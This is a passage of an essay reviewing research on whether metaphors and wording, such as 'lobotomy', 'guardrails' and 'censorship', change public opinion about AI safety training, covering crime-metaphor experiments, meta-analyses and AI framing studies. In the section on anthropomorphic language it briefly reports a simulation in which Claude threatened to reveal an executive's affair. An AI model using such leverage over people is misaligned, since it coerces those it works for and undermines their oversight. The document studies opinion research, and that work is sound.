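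Even perfect readership figures would not show whether anybody changed their mind. Chuan and colleagues say they do not assume that coverage causes public opinion, and Ryazanov and colleagues do not claim that ChatGPT's launch caused the language changes they found. The University of Manchester announcement is less careful. It suggests that coverage may influence how governments regulate AI, but the research it describes analyzed newspapers, not regulators.

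If a survey found Techdirt's readers more hostile to the FTC's proposal than Law360's readers, Masnick's headline might have persuaded them, or they might read Techdirt because they already shared its politics. If opinion shifted nationwide in July, the cause could be the proposal itself rather than anyone's description of it. Only an experiment that gave similar readers different headlines could separate these explanations.

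## Do metaphors change what people think about policy?

Psychologists were testing whether metaphors change people's views on policy well before chatbots became a subject of debate. The best-known experiments concern crime, and researchers still disagree about what they show.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

*Metaphors We Think With* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011) reports five experiments, cited by Maas, about crime in an invented city called Addison. The psychologists first asked 28 people what a city should do about a literal virus or wild beast. Everyone who imagined the virus wanted to find its source and stop it spreading, for instance with a vaccine or a public education campaign. Everyone who imagined the beast wanted to catch it and then kill or cage it. If metaphors carry such implications with them, people who read crime described as a virus or a beast should favor the corresponding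 remedies.

In the first experiment, 485 students at two Californian universities read a short report on crime in the city of Addison. Half read that crime was a "wild beast preying on" the city and "lurking in" every neighbourhood. The others read that it was a "virus infecting" the city and "plaguing" every neighbourhood. The rest of the report was the same for everyone and was mostly statistics, such as a rise in murders from 330 to over 500 in three years. The students then wrote what Addison should do. Two coders, who did not know which version each student had read, sorted the answers into enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, and social reform, such as better schools. Enforcement made up 74 per cent of the answers from students who read the "beast" version and 56 per cent from those who read the "virus" version.

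The metaphor changed support for enforcement, such as hiring more police, by 18 percentage points, but a majority favored enforcement under both wordings.

The other four experiments took place online, with Americans whose first language was English.

| Experiment | Where readers met the word | What they did | Enforcement after "beast" | Enforcement after "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In phrases at the start and in the middle | Proposed a remedy | 74% | 56% |
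| 2 | Once, in the first sentence | Proposed a remedy | 71% | 54% |
| 3 | In a request for a synonym, before a report with no beast or virus in it | Proposed a remedy | 64% | 65% |
| 4 | Once, in the first sentence | Chose a topic to investigate | 40% | 22% |
| 5 | Once, in the last sentence | Chose a topic to investigate | 31% | 36% |

Enforcement was not always the most popular response. In the second experiment, nearly a third of the participants asked only for more police, so Thibodeau and Boroditsky checked what each of them thought police were for. When they counted answers about deterring crime or educating the young as social reform, the share of participants favouring enforcement fell to 59 per cent after "beast" and 37 per cent after "virus". In the fourth experiment, where participants could see a list of four topics, most people in both groups preferred to look into schools or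 the economy.

In the third and fifth experiments, thinking about the word "beast" beforehand made no difference, and neither did reading the metaphor at the end of the report. Thibodeau and Boroditsky infer that a metaphor works by shaping how people understand what follows, so it has to come early. For example, the report's phrase "defense systems have weakened", used about the city, could describe a sick body or a poorly guarded town.

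They also call the influence covert. When they asked the students in the first experiment to underline the most influential part of the report, only 15 of the 485 chose the metaphor, and most chose the statistics. But with an 18-point gap, more than 80 per cent of students could have given the same answer under either wording, so many of those who credited the statistics may have been right.

### A failed replication and a reply

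In a follow-up, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013), participants chose from a list of remedies, and the metaphor still affected their choices. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, repeated this version four times, once in Dutch about the city of Almere and three times with Americans. They added a condition without a metaphor, in which crime was simply "a problem". For half the readers, they also removed phrases that might support the metaphor, so Addison had once been "secure" instead of "in good shape". In the first two experiments, they asked people for their preferences both before and after reading.

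None of the four experiments showed an effect of the metaphor. In the largest, 1,026 participants ranked five remedies, and each participant's score was the number of enforcement measures among their top two. The average score was 1.05 after "beast", 1.09 after "virus" and 1.10 after "problem". "Beast" was expected to produce the highest score but produced the lowest, though the differences are trivial.

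After people read about crime, their average score rose from 1.16 to 1.44 among the Dutch participants and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the first American experiment, whichever wording they saw. Some of the increase may come from asking people the same question twice within minutes. If the rest came from reading the text, the subject of an article can matter more than its metaphors. A story about a chatbot that helps a poisoner might raise support for restrictions whether the journalist called them guardrails or a muzzle.

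Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that Steen and colleagues had missed an effect in their data. The argument depended on how to classify one of the five remedies, neighbourhood watch programmes and community outreach, which both teams had counted as enforcement. On a scale from 0 for pure reform to 100 for pure enforcement, people had rated it 59 in the earlier research. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky collected new ratings in 2014, the average was 37, so they reclassified it as reform. They then combined 350 participants from Steen and colleagues' largest experiment with 526 new ones, and found that 34.0 per cent chose enforcement after "beast" and 29.6 per cent after "virus".

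The reclassification is reasonable, but the direction of the result depends on whether a neighbourhood watch is more like a police patrol or a youth club. Under the old classification, which relied on ratings from only 35 people, the same combined data showed a statistically significant effect in the opposite direction to the one predicted, with readers of "virus" keener on enforcement. The metaphor did seem to change people's choices, since 32 per cent chose the neighbourhood watch after "virus" and 20 per cent after "beast". However, people who read "virus" were somewhat less likely to choose jobs and welfare, contrary to the theory. The overall gap of 4.4 points could also be due to chance, and became statistically significant only in a model that adjusted for factors such as participants' age, sex and politics.

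Thibodeau and Boroditsky also ran a cleaner test, in which 521 people chose between more street patrols and school reform. Of those who read "beast", 61.0 per cent chose patrols, compared with 53.4 per cent of those who read "virus", so enforcement again led under both wordings. They report a significant result because slightly more than half of all answers matched the metaphor. But the direct difference between the two groups is 7.6 points, with a margin of error of about 8.5, so this experiment can't rule out chance either.

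In 2011, Thibodeau and Boroditsky reported that their metaphors divided people more than party politics did. The metaphors produced gaps of 18 to 22 points, while Republicans were 8 points more likely than other participants to favour enforcement. In the later data, party made the bigger difference. When the choice was between patrols and schools, 70.7 per cent of Republicans and 48.8 per cent of Democrats preferred patrols, a gap nearly three times as large as the one between "beast" and "virus".

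### What still divides the two teams

The teams disagree about what to compare a metaphor with. Steen and colleagues want a neutral wording, because a difference between "beast" and "virus" doesn't show which word influenced people. Thibodeau and Boroditsky answer that "problem" isn't neutral. When people rated how severe each sentence made crime seem, from 0 to 100, "beast" averaged 80, "virus" 78 and "problem" 58. "Horrific problem" was closer to the metaphors, at 81, but people found it a much more ordinary thing to say. Thibodeau and Boroditsky add that when researchers assign people to wordings at random, a difference between the groups is enough to show that wording matters.

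Both points are sound, but they answer different questions. Suppose that people who read about a "lobotomised" chatbot were more hostile to safety training than people who read about its "guardrails". This would show that the choice of word matters, but not that "lobotomised" had made anybody hostile, since "guardrails" might account for the whole difference by reassuring people. To measure each word's effect, researchers would need a third group who read a plain description, and they would have to make sure that it was no duller than the other two.

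Thibodeau and Boroditsky consider the effect of metaphor reliable, while Steen and colleagues think researchers should ask under what conditions metaphors have any effect. The metaphors they tested probably affect some readers, but by much less than the original 18 points.

### What the experiments show when combined

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments, so it depends less on how one team classified one answer. Two meta-analyses, by Sopory and Dillard (2002) and Van Stee (2018), compared metaphorical messages with literal ones on many subjects. Both concluded that the metaphorical messages were more persuasive.

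*Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) is more relevant to policy because it covers only political subjects. It combines 91 studies from 2000 to 2017, with 34,783 participants. It includes only studies that tested a version without the metaphor, so it leaves out the 2011 crime experiments but includes the four by Steen and colleagues. The average effect size (d) was 0.11, meaning that the averages of the groups with and without the metaphor differed by 0.11 standard deviations. By convention, an effect of around 0.2 or below is small.

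That average combines small effects from metaphorical words with larger effects from metaphorical concepts. In 55 of the studies, researchers changed particular words, for instance by describing the euro crisis with phrases such as "under fire". The average effect was only 0.04. The other 36 studies concerned a metaphorical way of thinking about a subject, which a text can express without using any metaphorical words. For example, an article about who is ahead in an election and what tactics the candidates are using treats the election as a game or a war, even if nobody in it "runs" or "attacks". The average effect in these studies was 0.22.

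To see what 0.04 means in practice, suppose that support for a policy follows a bell curve, and that people back the policy if they fall above a certain point. If a metaphor moves everyone by d standard deviations, the share of supporters becomes

Φ(z + d),

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x, and z is the value that gives the original level of support. If half the public supports the policy to begin with, z is 0. Near the middle of the curve, one standard deviation's width holds people at a rate of about 40 per cent of the population. The shift is therefore about 0.04 × 40 = 1.6 percentage points, and support rises from 50 to 51.6 per cent. In a poll of 1,000 people, 16 would change their answer, which is well within the poll's margin of error. The same calculation gives 4.4 points for the overall average of 0.11, and 8.7 points for metaphors as concepts.

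Effects this small help explain why individual experiments contradict one another. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.04, researchers would need about 9,800 people in each of two groups. Steen and colleagues had about 340 for each wording in their largest experiment. The first result from Addison, converted the same way, is a d of about 0.5. It compares two metaphors that pull in opposite directions, so one would expect a larger effect, but not one this large.

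The figure for concepts is harder to interpret. Brugman and colleagues classified a study as metaphorical if its frame had a metaphorical name, such as "strategy frame" or "conflict frame". But an article about a candidate's strategy contains different facts from one about the candidate's policies, and readers may respond to those facts. Likewise, a journalist could portray a chatbot as muzzled without using the word, by listing the questions it refuses and asking who benefits from its silence. If readers became angry, they might be reacting to the list rather than to the metaphor.

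Metaphors seem to affect beliefs more than policy preferences. In the studies of metaphorical words, the average effect was 0.27 on beliefs, such as who is to blame or how serious a threat is, and 0.03 on attitudes, such as support for a policy. Only 16 studies measured beliefs, and the true effect on beliefs could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.48. There was no clear effect on what people intended to do. If the pattern holds for AI, calling safety training a "lobotomy" could convince readers that a company has damaged its chatbot without making them want a law against it.

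Even these small averages may be too high. Studies in journals had an average effect of 0.13, compared with 0.05 for dissertations, conference papers and a book chapter, and small studies tended to report larger effects than big ones. Both patterns suggest that some studies finding weak or no effects were never published. Brugman and colleagues argue that a small effect can still matter when a few votes decide an election. That is true, but it also applies to many other small influences.

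Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, reviewed 138 experiments on political framing of all kinds, with or without metaphors. They found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behaviour. A medium effect is conventionally a d of about 0.5, which would raise support from 50 to 69 per cent. It would be a mistake to cite these larger effects as evidence for the power of a metaphor, because frames can change far more than a word. They can introduce new arguments or recast a gain as a loss, as in Kahneman and Tversky's experiment on lives saved and lives lost.

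### Metaphors and loaded labels

Opponents of the American estate tax call it the "death tax". The phrase is literal, although it is often mentioned alongside political metaphors, because the tax falls due when somebody dies. It draws attention to the death and away from the size of the estate, and it may suggest that everyone will pay, although the federal tax exempts all but the largest estates. Critics of the phrase can fairly call it misleading, but not false. "Lobotomy", by contrast, is a metaphor when applied to a chatbot's safety training, because the training involves no surgery.

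Among the words used for safety training, "lobotomy", "muzzle" and "leash" are plainly metaphors. "Censorship" is closer to a loaded label, because some restrictions on chatbots are censorship in the ordinary sense and people disagree about which ones. "Guardrails" began as a metaphor, but many engineers now use it as the ordinary name for a piece of software and may no longer think of roads.

We can learn little about labels such as "censorship" from the average effects of metaphorical words. If "censorship" turned people against safety training, it might be because they believed the accusation, which is a factual claim about what a company has done. They could then change their minds on learning that the chatbot had only refused to explain how to make a nerve agent. A metaphor such as "lobotomy" is harder to correct with facts, because the person who used it can reply that they never meant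 it literally.

### Rival frames, prior opinions and party loyalty

Participants in most of these experiments read a single text that favored one side. Outside the laboratory people hear both sides, which tends to weaken the effect of either. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested arguments about a plan to limit a city's growth, after having other people rate the arguments' strength. A strong argument on its own, such as the need to preserve open space, moved opinion considerably. When participants also read a strong opposing argument, such as the economic cost, the two largely cancelled out. Repeating a weak argument had little effect, and a weak argument set against a strong one could even push opinion the other way.

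Amsalem and Zoizner found the same pattern across the wider literature, with only small effects in the more realistic studies in which frames competed. Frames compete constantly in debates about safety training. Someone who reads that a chatbot has been "censored" will probably also read that it needs "guardrails", sometimes in the same article. But people who follow only one side's media see fewer competing frames, so they are less protected from any one frame's influence.

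Existing opinions also limit the effect. Steen and colleagues asked for people's preferences in advance in two experiments. People who had ranked an enforcement measure first had about 7 times the odds of doing so again afterwards in one experiment, and about 14 times in the other, compared with people who had not. The researchers detected no additional effect from the metaphor. In the original crime experiments, 63 per cent of Democrats and independents gave answers that matched their metaphor, against 49 per cent of Republicans, which is about the share expected if the metaphor had no effect on Republicans.

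Research on crime metaphors is an uncertain guide to how metaphors affect views on AI policy. Fewer people have firm views about how to train a chatbot than about crime, which could give metaphors more influence. Steen and colleagues raise a similar possibility when they suggest that readers may rely on a metaphor only if they need it to understand the subject. But they also note that research on political knowledge is contradictory. Some studies find that people who know little are easier to sway, while others find that people need some knowledge before a frame can affect them. Some researchers have since tested AI metaphors directly.

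Party loyalty can override framing when people receive an elite cue, a signal from a politician or party about which side to take. In experiments on oil drilling and immigration published in 2013, Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus varied the strength of the arguments and told some participants that the parties were sharply divided. Those participants tended to follow their own party, even when the other side had the stronger argument.

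The effect of a word is easy to confuse with an elite cue, which is the influence of the politician who says it. When Vance calls AI regulation "censorship", Republicans who then oppose it may be responding to the word or to Vance. If they would have opposed it just as much had he called it "red tape", the choice of word made no difference. A researcher could separate the two effects by attributing each word to politicians of both parties, or to nobody.

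Thibodeau has also become more cautious about how much a metaphor can influence people. Flusberg, Holmes, Thibodeau and colleagues (2024) reviewed the research on framing and concluded that framing is powerful but its effects are "not inevitable", because people can always reframe an issue for themselves.

### When a metaphor is too strong

Most of the metaphors in these experiments are fairly mild. *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017), a review of 109 studies, found that the metaphors in research analysing real political language tended to be more negative and more extreme than those in research measuring people's responses. So experimenters have often not tested the metaphors that alarm scholars most, and an average effect drawn from phrases like "under fire" may be a poor guide to the effect of "lobotomy".

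A vivid metaphor can put readers off instead of persuading them. The linguist Christopher Hart tested metaphors from anti-immigration rhetoric that compare migrants to animals or to an invading army, and found that metaphors this extreme can provoke resistance. A plausible reason is that readers notice them. People who read that crime was a "virus" mostly paid no attention to the word, but people who read that migrants are animals can see that the writer wants them to feel disgust, and they may object to the writer as well as to the claim.

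"Lobotomy" seems likely to have the same problem. It compares a software update to an operation that ruined thousands of lives, and a reader who has just watched the chatbot write a competent essay has an immediate reason to reject the comparison. "Guardrails" is so familiar that few readers would question it. If a metaphor has to go unnoticed to influence people, "guardrails" has the advantage, although Steen and colleagues cite other research in which metaphors were more persuasive when people recognised them as metaphors.

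People who use the word "lobotomy" might not mind if the general public resists it. The users who mourned Sydney and Replika's companions were mostly talking to one another, and the word expressed a grievance they already shared. An extreme metaphor can hold a group together or attract a headline without persuading anyone outside the group. In experiments that measure the average opinion of strangers, such a metaphor would appear to fail.

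## Does the wording of a text change what people think about AI?

Several research teams have tested whether the wording of a text changes readers' opinions of AI. Some changed only the wording, while others changed the arguments. So far, changing the arguments has usually had a larger effect.

### "Think" or "process"

Critics of AI journalism often object to describing AI in human terms, such as saying that a chatbot "understands" a question, because they expect this to mislead readers about what the software can do. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), by Hou, Hao and colleagues, tested whether such language affects readers' opinions. The answer also matters for metaphors about safety training, since "lobotomy" and "upbringing" both imply that a model has something like a mind.

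Between January and May 2026, the researchers surveyed Americans with no background in computer science, gave them seven or eight pages of articles to read, and surveyed them again. After dropping people who failed a comprehension test, they had 815 participants. Four groups read neutral explanatory articles about either language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products. Each set came in two versions. One version says that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", where the other has "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth group, of 97 people, read unedited extracts about the dangers of AI, including an account of a simulation in which Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair.

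The surveys asked who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of it, whether it will replace doctors, teachers and other experts, how far testing can make it safe, and whether it is good for society. This produced 13 measures of opinion. For each one, Hou and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor, which is the number of times better the data fit one hypothesis than another:

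BF₁₀ = P(data | an effect) / P(data | no effect).

A factor of 10 means that the results were ten times as likely if the text had an effect as if it had none. The researchers treat the evidence as inconclusive when the factor is between 1/3 and 3.

Across both subjects combined, 366 people had read human-like language and 352 had not. On 12 of the 13 measures, the data fitted "no effect" about four to nine times better than an effect. The result for the other measure, whether AI will match human teachers, was inconclusive. The articles about danger lowered people's average rating of AI's effect on society by 0.40 points on a five-point scale (Bayes factor 147,324) and their average confidence in safety testing by 0.32 points (Bayes factor 36.87). Using human-like rather than plainer language changed the same two averages by only about 0.03 points.

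The figures for the danger articles compare people's answers before and after reading, without a control group, and the two surveys asked different questions on some topics. That probably doesn't explain the fall in confidence in testing, because confidence rose in the other four groups. All five groups agreed less with the statements about losing control in the second survey, presumably because those statements were more extreme, such as that humans might be unable to turn AI off. Agreement fell least among people who had read about danger, by 0.14 points compared with 0.29 to 0.75 in the other groups, so the articles may have increased their worry about losing control, and the change in questions may have hidden this effect.

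Hou and colleagues also tested whether readers pick up human-like language by asking participants, before and after reading, to describe a picture of a conversation with a chatbot. They found weak evidence that people who had read such language were no more likely to use it themselves.

### What an experiment of this size can miss

Whether 718 people are enough depends on how large an effect one expects. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, researchers need about

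n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

people in each group. A difference has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The 0.84 is the extra margin that gives a real effect an 80 per cent chance of passing that threshold. With about 360 people in each group, the smallest effect that meets this standard is a *d* of roughly 0.21.

| True effect (d) | Change in support, starting from 50% | People needed in each group | Chance of detection with 360 in each |
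|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1.6 points | 9,800 | 8% |
| 0.1 | 4 points | 1,570 | 27% |
| 0.21 | 8 points | 360 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 19 points | 63 | Almost certain |

The first row shows the average effect of metaphorical words in the meta-analysis by Brugman and colleagues. An experiment the size of Hou and colleagues' would almost always miss an effect that small, and would usually miss one more than twice as large. The formula is only a rough guide because Hou and colleagues compared changes in each person's answers and relied mainly on Bayes factors. However, their significance tests lead to the same conclusion.

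Bayes factors don't remove the problem, because they compare "no effect" with an effect of some assumed size. Hou and colleagues assumed effects of around half a point on a five-point scale. If the real effect were a tenth of that, the data would look much like no effect, and the Bayes factor would favour "no effect". They also repeated the analysis with other assumed sizes. For the articles on language models, seven of the 13 measures clearly favoured no effect under the original assumption, but only two did when the assumed effect was halved. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large immediate effect of human-like language, but weak evidence against a small one.

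Hou and colleagues acknowledge this and add that small effects could matter if people encounter the same language repeatedly. Participants read their articles once, in sessions that averaged 38 minutes. Someone who follows AI news may read the word "guardrails" every week for years, and experiments of this kind cannot measure the effect of that repetition.

### Reassuring words in a worrying article

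In at least one experiment, the way a chatbot was described made a clear difference. Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026), in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, showed 862 people in Germany a short news article about a chatbot that had answered patients' questions better than doctors did. The article emphasised progress for half the participants and risk for the other half. Each version came in three forms, which described the chatbot as warm and empathetic, as precise and objective, or in neither way.

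Describing the chatbot as precise and objective raised trust in AI by 0.48 points on a seven-point scale in the article about risk, but made no difference in the article about progress. Silva Luna and colleagues had expected such descriptions to raise trust most when the news was good. They suggest that the description reassured readers whom the rest of the risk article had worried.

The result contradicts Hou and colleagues' less than it first appears to. "Precise" and "objective" are compliments, so readers who believe them learn something favourable about the chatbot, while readers who see "process" instead of "think" learn very little. "Guardrails" is more like a compliment because it implies that somebody has taken precautions, so it might also be most reassuring in an alarming story. That is only a guess, because the German participants read about a chatbot's manner, not about safety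 measures.

Silva Luna and colleagues had planned to exclude participants who gave the same answer to every item in more than one block of questions. That rule would have removed 73.5 per cent of participants, so the researchers relaxed it before analysing the results. This was probably the only practical choice, but the high percentage suggests that many participants weren't paying close attention. Careless answers usually hide an effect instead of creating one, so they probably don't explain the increase in trust.

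In a second experiment, 868 people read an article about AI and labour shortages and then talked to a chatbot about brain–computer interfaces. Whether the article emphasised progress or risk had no direct effect on their trust in the chatbot, although the risk version made them more afraid. They may have judged the chatbot by their own conversation with it. If so, descriptions of safety training could have less influence on people who use chatbots every day. However, the article and the conversation were about different subjects, which might also explain the result.

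### Changing the argument

Most experiments on how people respond to texts about AI have changed what the text claims. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports one such experiment, run in March 2020, well before ChatGPT. All 1,936 participants, who were American adults, read a definition of AI. One group also read that AI can improve lives and solve many of the world's problems (the "social progress" frame). A second group instead read that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity" (the "Pandora's box" frame). A third group read both statements, and a fourth read only the definition.

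On a scale from 0 to 4, average support for AI was 2.59 among people who read the hopeful sentence and 2.41 among those who read the alarming one, an effect size of 0.17. People who read neither sentence averaged 2.50, which was not significantly different from either group. But each gap was about 0.1 standard deviations, and detecting a gap that small reliably would have required 1,570 people per group instead of roughly 500. Bingaman and colleagues therefore can't determine whether hope raised support, fear lowered it, or both.

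The study also varied the pictures beside the text. The pictures had no clear effect by themselves, but they did in combination with the sentences. Support was highest (2.70) among people who saw the hopeful sentence with pictures of the virtual assistants Siri and Alexa, and lowest (2.22) among those who saw the alarming sentence with pictures of murderous machines from *The Terminator* and *Avengers* films. There were 16 combinations with about 120 people in each, so chance probably exaggerates this gap. Even so, a headline about "lobotomised" chatbots could have more effect beside a picture of an operating theatre than alone.

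Participants in the experiment read a literal prediction that AI could end humanity, and anyone who believed it had a good reason to support AI less. None of them read about a box, so the experiment did not test a metaphor, though the name "Pandora's box" suggests it did.

Full articles seem to have more influence than single sentences. In May 2024, researchers gave Americans a mock news article of about 400 words on either the benefits or the risks of AI for health care, jobs, public safety and education. On a seven-point scale, people who read about benefits rated AI's future impact 0.40 points higher than people who read no article, and people who read about risks rated it 0.80 points lower. Support for federal regulation changed much less, rising 0.21 points after the article on risks and not falling significantly after the one on benefits. Brugman and colleagues' meta-analysis also found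 larger effects on beliefs than on policy preferences. The effects in the 2024 experiment may be slightly too large, because the researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article but could not remove equally hasty people from the group without an article.

Information about one consequence of AI can also affect support for regulation. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans either good or bad news about AI's effect on the environment. Good news lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies to people who adopt AI-enabled technology, while bad news did the opposite. Whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message made little difference. Politicians might well have made more difference, since their messages also act as elite cues.

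The largest of these experiments is also the closest to an actual political debate. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Participants read either nothing or one of three invented political statements, each three paragraphs long. The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs from automation and AI, and promised policies to promote them. The pessimistic statement predicted job losses and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced statement combined the two.

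Among people who read no statement, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The effect on people's reasons was larger. After the pessimistic statement, the share who mentioned job losses when explaining their view rose by 12.1 points. Yet all three statements, even the optimistic one, slightly increased support for education and for redistribution, a category that included minimum wages and unemployment benefits.

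The pessimistic statement's effect on demand for intervention is equivalent to a *d* of about 0.19. The statement was three paragraphs of predictions and promises, so replacing one word in it would probably have a smaller effect.

Battiston and colleagues also offered participants real petitions on Change.org. Nearly 43 per cent said they would sign one, but only about 3 per cent did. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced people's willingness to sign by about 3 points. The statements also made opinion less polarised, because people who started out hopeful about AI responded more to the pessimistic statement, and people who started out fearful responded more to the optimistic one. This is encouraging, but the invented statements came from no party, so they contained no elite cue.

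### Telling people that ChatGPT is biased

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports the closest test of the "woke AI" charge. In December 2025 and early January 2026, the researchers recruited 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most academic economists on some question. Some believed, for instance, that tax cuts pay for themselves, and others that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each then had a short conversation with ChatGPT, which had instructions to change their mind without saying anything untrue.

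Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw only a waiting screen. Another quarter read that AI systems may be biased despite their designers' efforts, but not in which direction. The remaining half read that ChatGPT might be biased against their own political side. Participants closer to the Republicans read that such models learn from a lot of left-leaning material, such as mainstream media and academic sources, while those closer to the Democrats read the same about right-leaning material, such as cable news and conservative websites. Half of this last group also read about political donations by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from the opposing party, either Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi.

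| What people saw first | Average fall in agreement with the mistaken view (0–4 scale) | Loss of persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting screen | 1.20 | – |
| Warning of bias against their party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same warning, with Altman's donations and photograph | 0.86 | 28% |

The general warning about bias had no detectable effect. ChatGPT became less persuasive only when people read that it leaned towards the other party. Among people who saw this stronger warning, 22.1 per cent abandoned their original view completely, compared with 34.4 per cent of those who saw the waiting screen. The warning's effect was similar for Republicans and Democrats, although Republicans were more likely to suspect ChatGPT of bias before they were warned.

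People who had seen the stronger warning about bias wrote longer messages to ChatGPT and argued with it more. The warning also made them less trusting of chatbots generally afterwards (effect size 0.10) and less willing to have politicians use AI to gather information on policy (effect size 0.24).

DiGiuseppe and Robison used only factual information and genuine photographs, so they deceived nobody in the strict sense. But they selected different facts for the two parties and gave them opposite impressions of the same model. This is framing by omission, as Entman described it. A warning can therefore be effective whether or not the model is biased in the direction described.

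The experiment didn't test the effect of the word "woke". Its warnings used phrases such as "liberal skew", which make the same accusation in the language of a product notice. They also attributed the skew to training data, whereas Musk and Andreessen mainly blame deliberate choices by developers. An accusation of deliberate bias might have a stronger effect, or a weaker one if readers recognised it as a familiar political attack and discounted it.

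The results give safety advocates a practical reason to take the accusation seriously. A chatbot that can correct a false belief about taxes can presumably also correct one about vaccines, and it will do so less well for people who think its developer is on the other side. But the warning removed only about a quarter of ChatGPT's influence, at least in a single conversation about economics.

### The metaphors people choose for themselves

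All these experiments gave people a text that researchers had written or selected. Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, instead asked Americans for their own metaphors. In each of 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024, they asked about 1,000 people to complete the sentence "AI is like…". They sorted the nearly 12,000 usable answers into 20 groups, by computer and by hand.

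The most common metaphors for AI were a tool and a brain, at about 10 per cent each, followed by a search engine at 9 per cent. About 4 per cent of people compared AI to a child and 2 per cent to an animal. One person said it worked like training a dog to do tricks, and another called it "a tame wolf". People who compare AI to a brain, a child or an animal already have in mind something that can be lobotomised, brought up or put on a leash. Someone who thinks of AI as a calculator may find all three ideas strange.

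Human-like metaphors became 34 per cent more common over the period. More people compared AI to a teacher, a friend or an assistant, and fewer to a computer or a search engine. If that trend has continued, accusations that a chatbot has been harmed may sound more natural to the public now than they did when Microsoft restricted Bing Chat.

People's metaphors were related to their attitudes, but fairly weakly. Those who called AI a "thief" (only 57 people) trusted it less and were less willing to use it, while those who compared it to a brain or a god trusted it more. Age, gender, race and experience of using AI explained 12 per cent of the variation in trust, and which of the 20 metaphors a person chose explained another 3 per cent. For willingness to use AI, the figures were 10 and 2 per cent. Scores that a computer calculated from the wording of each answer, for how warm, competent and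 human-like it made AI seem, explained a further 5 or 6 per cent.

None of this shows that metaphors cause trust or distrust. The distrust can come first, as when an illustrator who believes that AI companies have stolen her work calls AI a thief. Cheng and colleagues say that their data can't establish cause, and that asking for the metaphor first might have influenced the answers about trust. They also asked about AI rather than safety training, so their data don't show how many Americans would spontaneously describe safety training as a muzzle, or whether most have any picture of it.

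### An experiment on "lobotomy" and "guardrails"

No study cited here compares "lobotomy", "muzzle", "censorship" and "guardrails" as descriptions of safety training, so anyone who says that one of these words has made the public support or oppose that training is extrapolating from research on other words.

Hou and colleagues' results imply that "lobotomy" would have little effect just by suggesting that a model has a mind. DiGiuseppe and Robison's results imply that an accusation can have an effect when people believe it concerns them. "Censorship" seems the most likely of the four words to have this kind of effect, because a reader who hears that a chatbot has been censored may wonder whether the missing opinions are their own. If so, the effect should be much larger when the text names the party whose views the company has suppressed.

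To test this directly, researchers would give everyone the same facts about a chatbot, such as what it refuses to do and how its developer trained it, and change only the word used to describe the training. They would need to test both a refusal to discuss politics and a refusal to explain how to spread a virus, because "censorship" suits the first better than the second. They should also ask separately whether people think the training has harmed the chatbot and whether they want a law about it.

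Such an experiment would need about 11,000 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 for any given word. This assumes five groups of about 2,230 people, one for each of the four words and one for a plain description, and a stricter significance threshold to allow for the four comparisons. An experiment of this size is feasible, since Battiston and colleagues surveyed about as many people. If the true effect were 0.04, the experiment would need nearly 70,000.

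## Does support for AI rules depend on the wording of the poll?

Campaigners with opposite aims all cite polls to show that the public agrees with them. In the experiments on metaphors, researchers gave different wordings to randomly chosen groups. A poll usually gives everyone the same wording, so the effect of the wording is harder to see. The answer options and the dangers mentioned in the question often matter more than any single word.

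### Guardrails, a ban or no rules

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports how 1,007 likely American voters chose between pairs of policies in June 2026. The institute favours government oversight of advanced AI. Voters preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78 per cent to 8, and preferred those standards to a ban on more powerful AI by 66 to 21. They preferred a ban to no regulation by 63 to 17.

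These answers are consistent, since most people seem to put standards first, a ban second and no regulation last. But support for the same ban is 63 per cent in one question and 21 per cent in another, so campaigners on either side could accurately quote a figure that favours them.

The questions, printed in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), offered voters "Regulatory guardrails" and did not use the phrase "mandatory standards". They described this option as including "preventing AI from being used to create bioweapons and from evading human control". Under the "No regulation" option, users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity. The 78 per cent therefore measures support for preventing bioweapons as well as support for regulation. The questions also came late in the survey, after several others had mentioned bioweapons, cyberattacks and the loss of human control.

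The institute says that its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached", but these three mention no drawback of regulation, such as slower innovation. Other questions gave both sides. After reading that government testing of AI models could slow American development, 59 per cent of voters supported the testing and 23 per cent opposed it. The word "guardrails" doesn't seem essential either, because compulsory government review beat voluntary review by 65 to 22 in a question that didn't use it.

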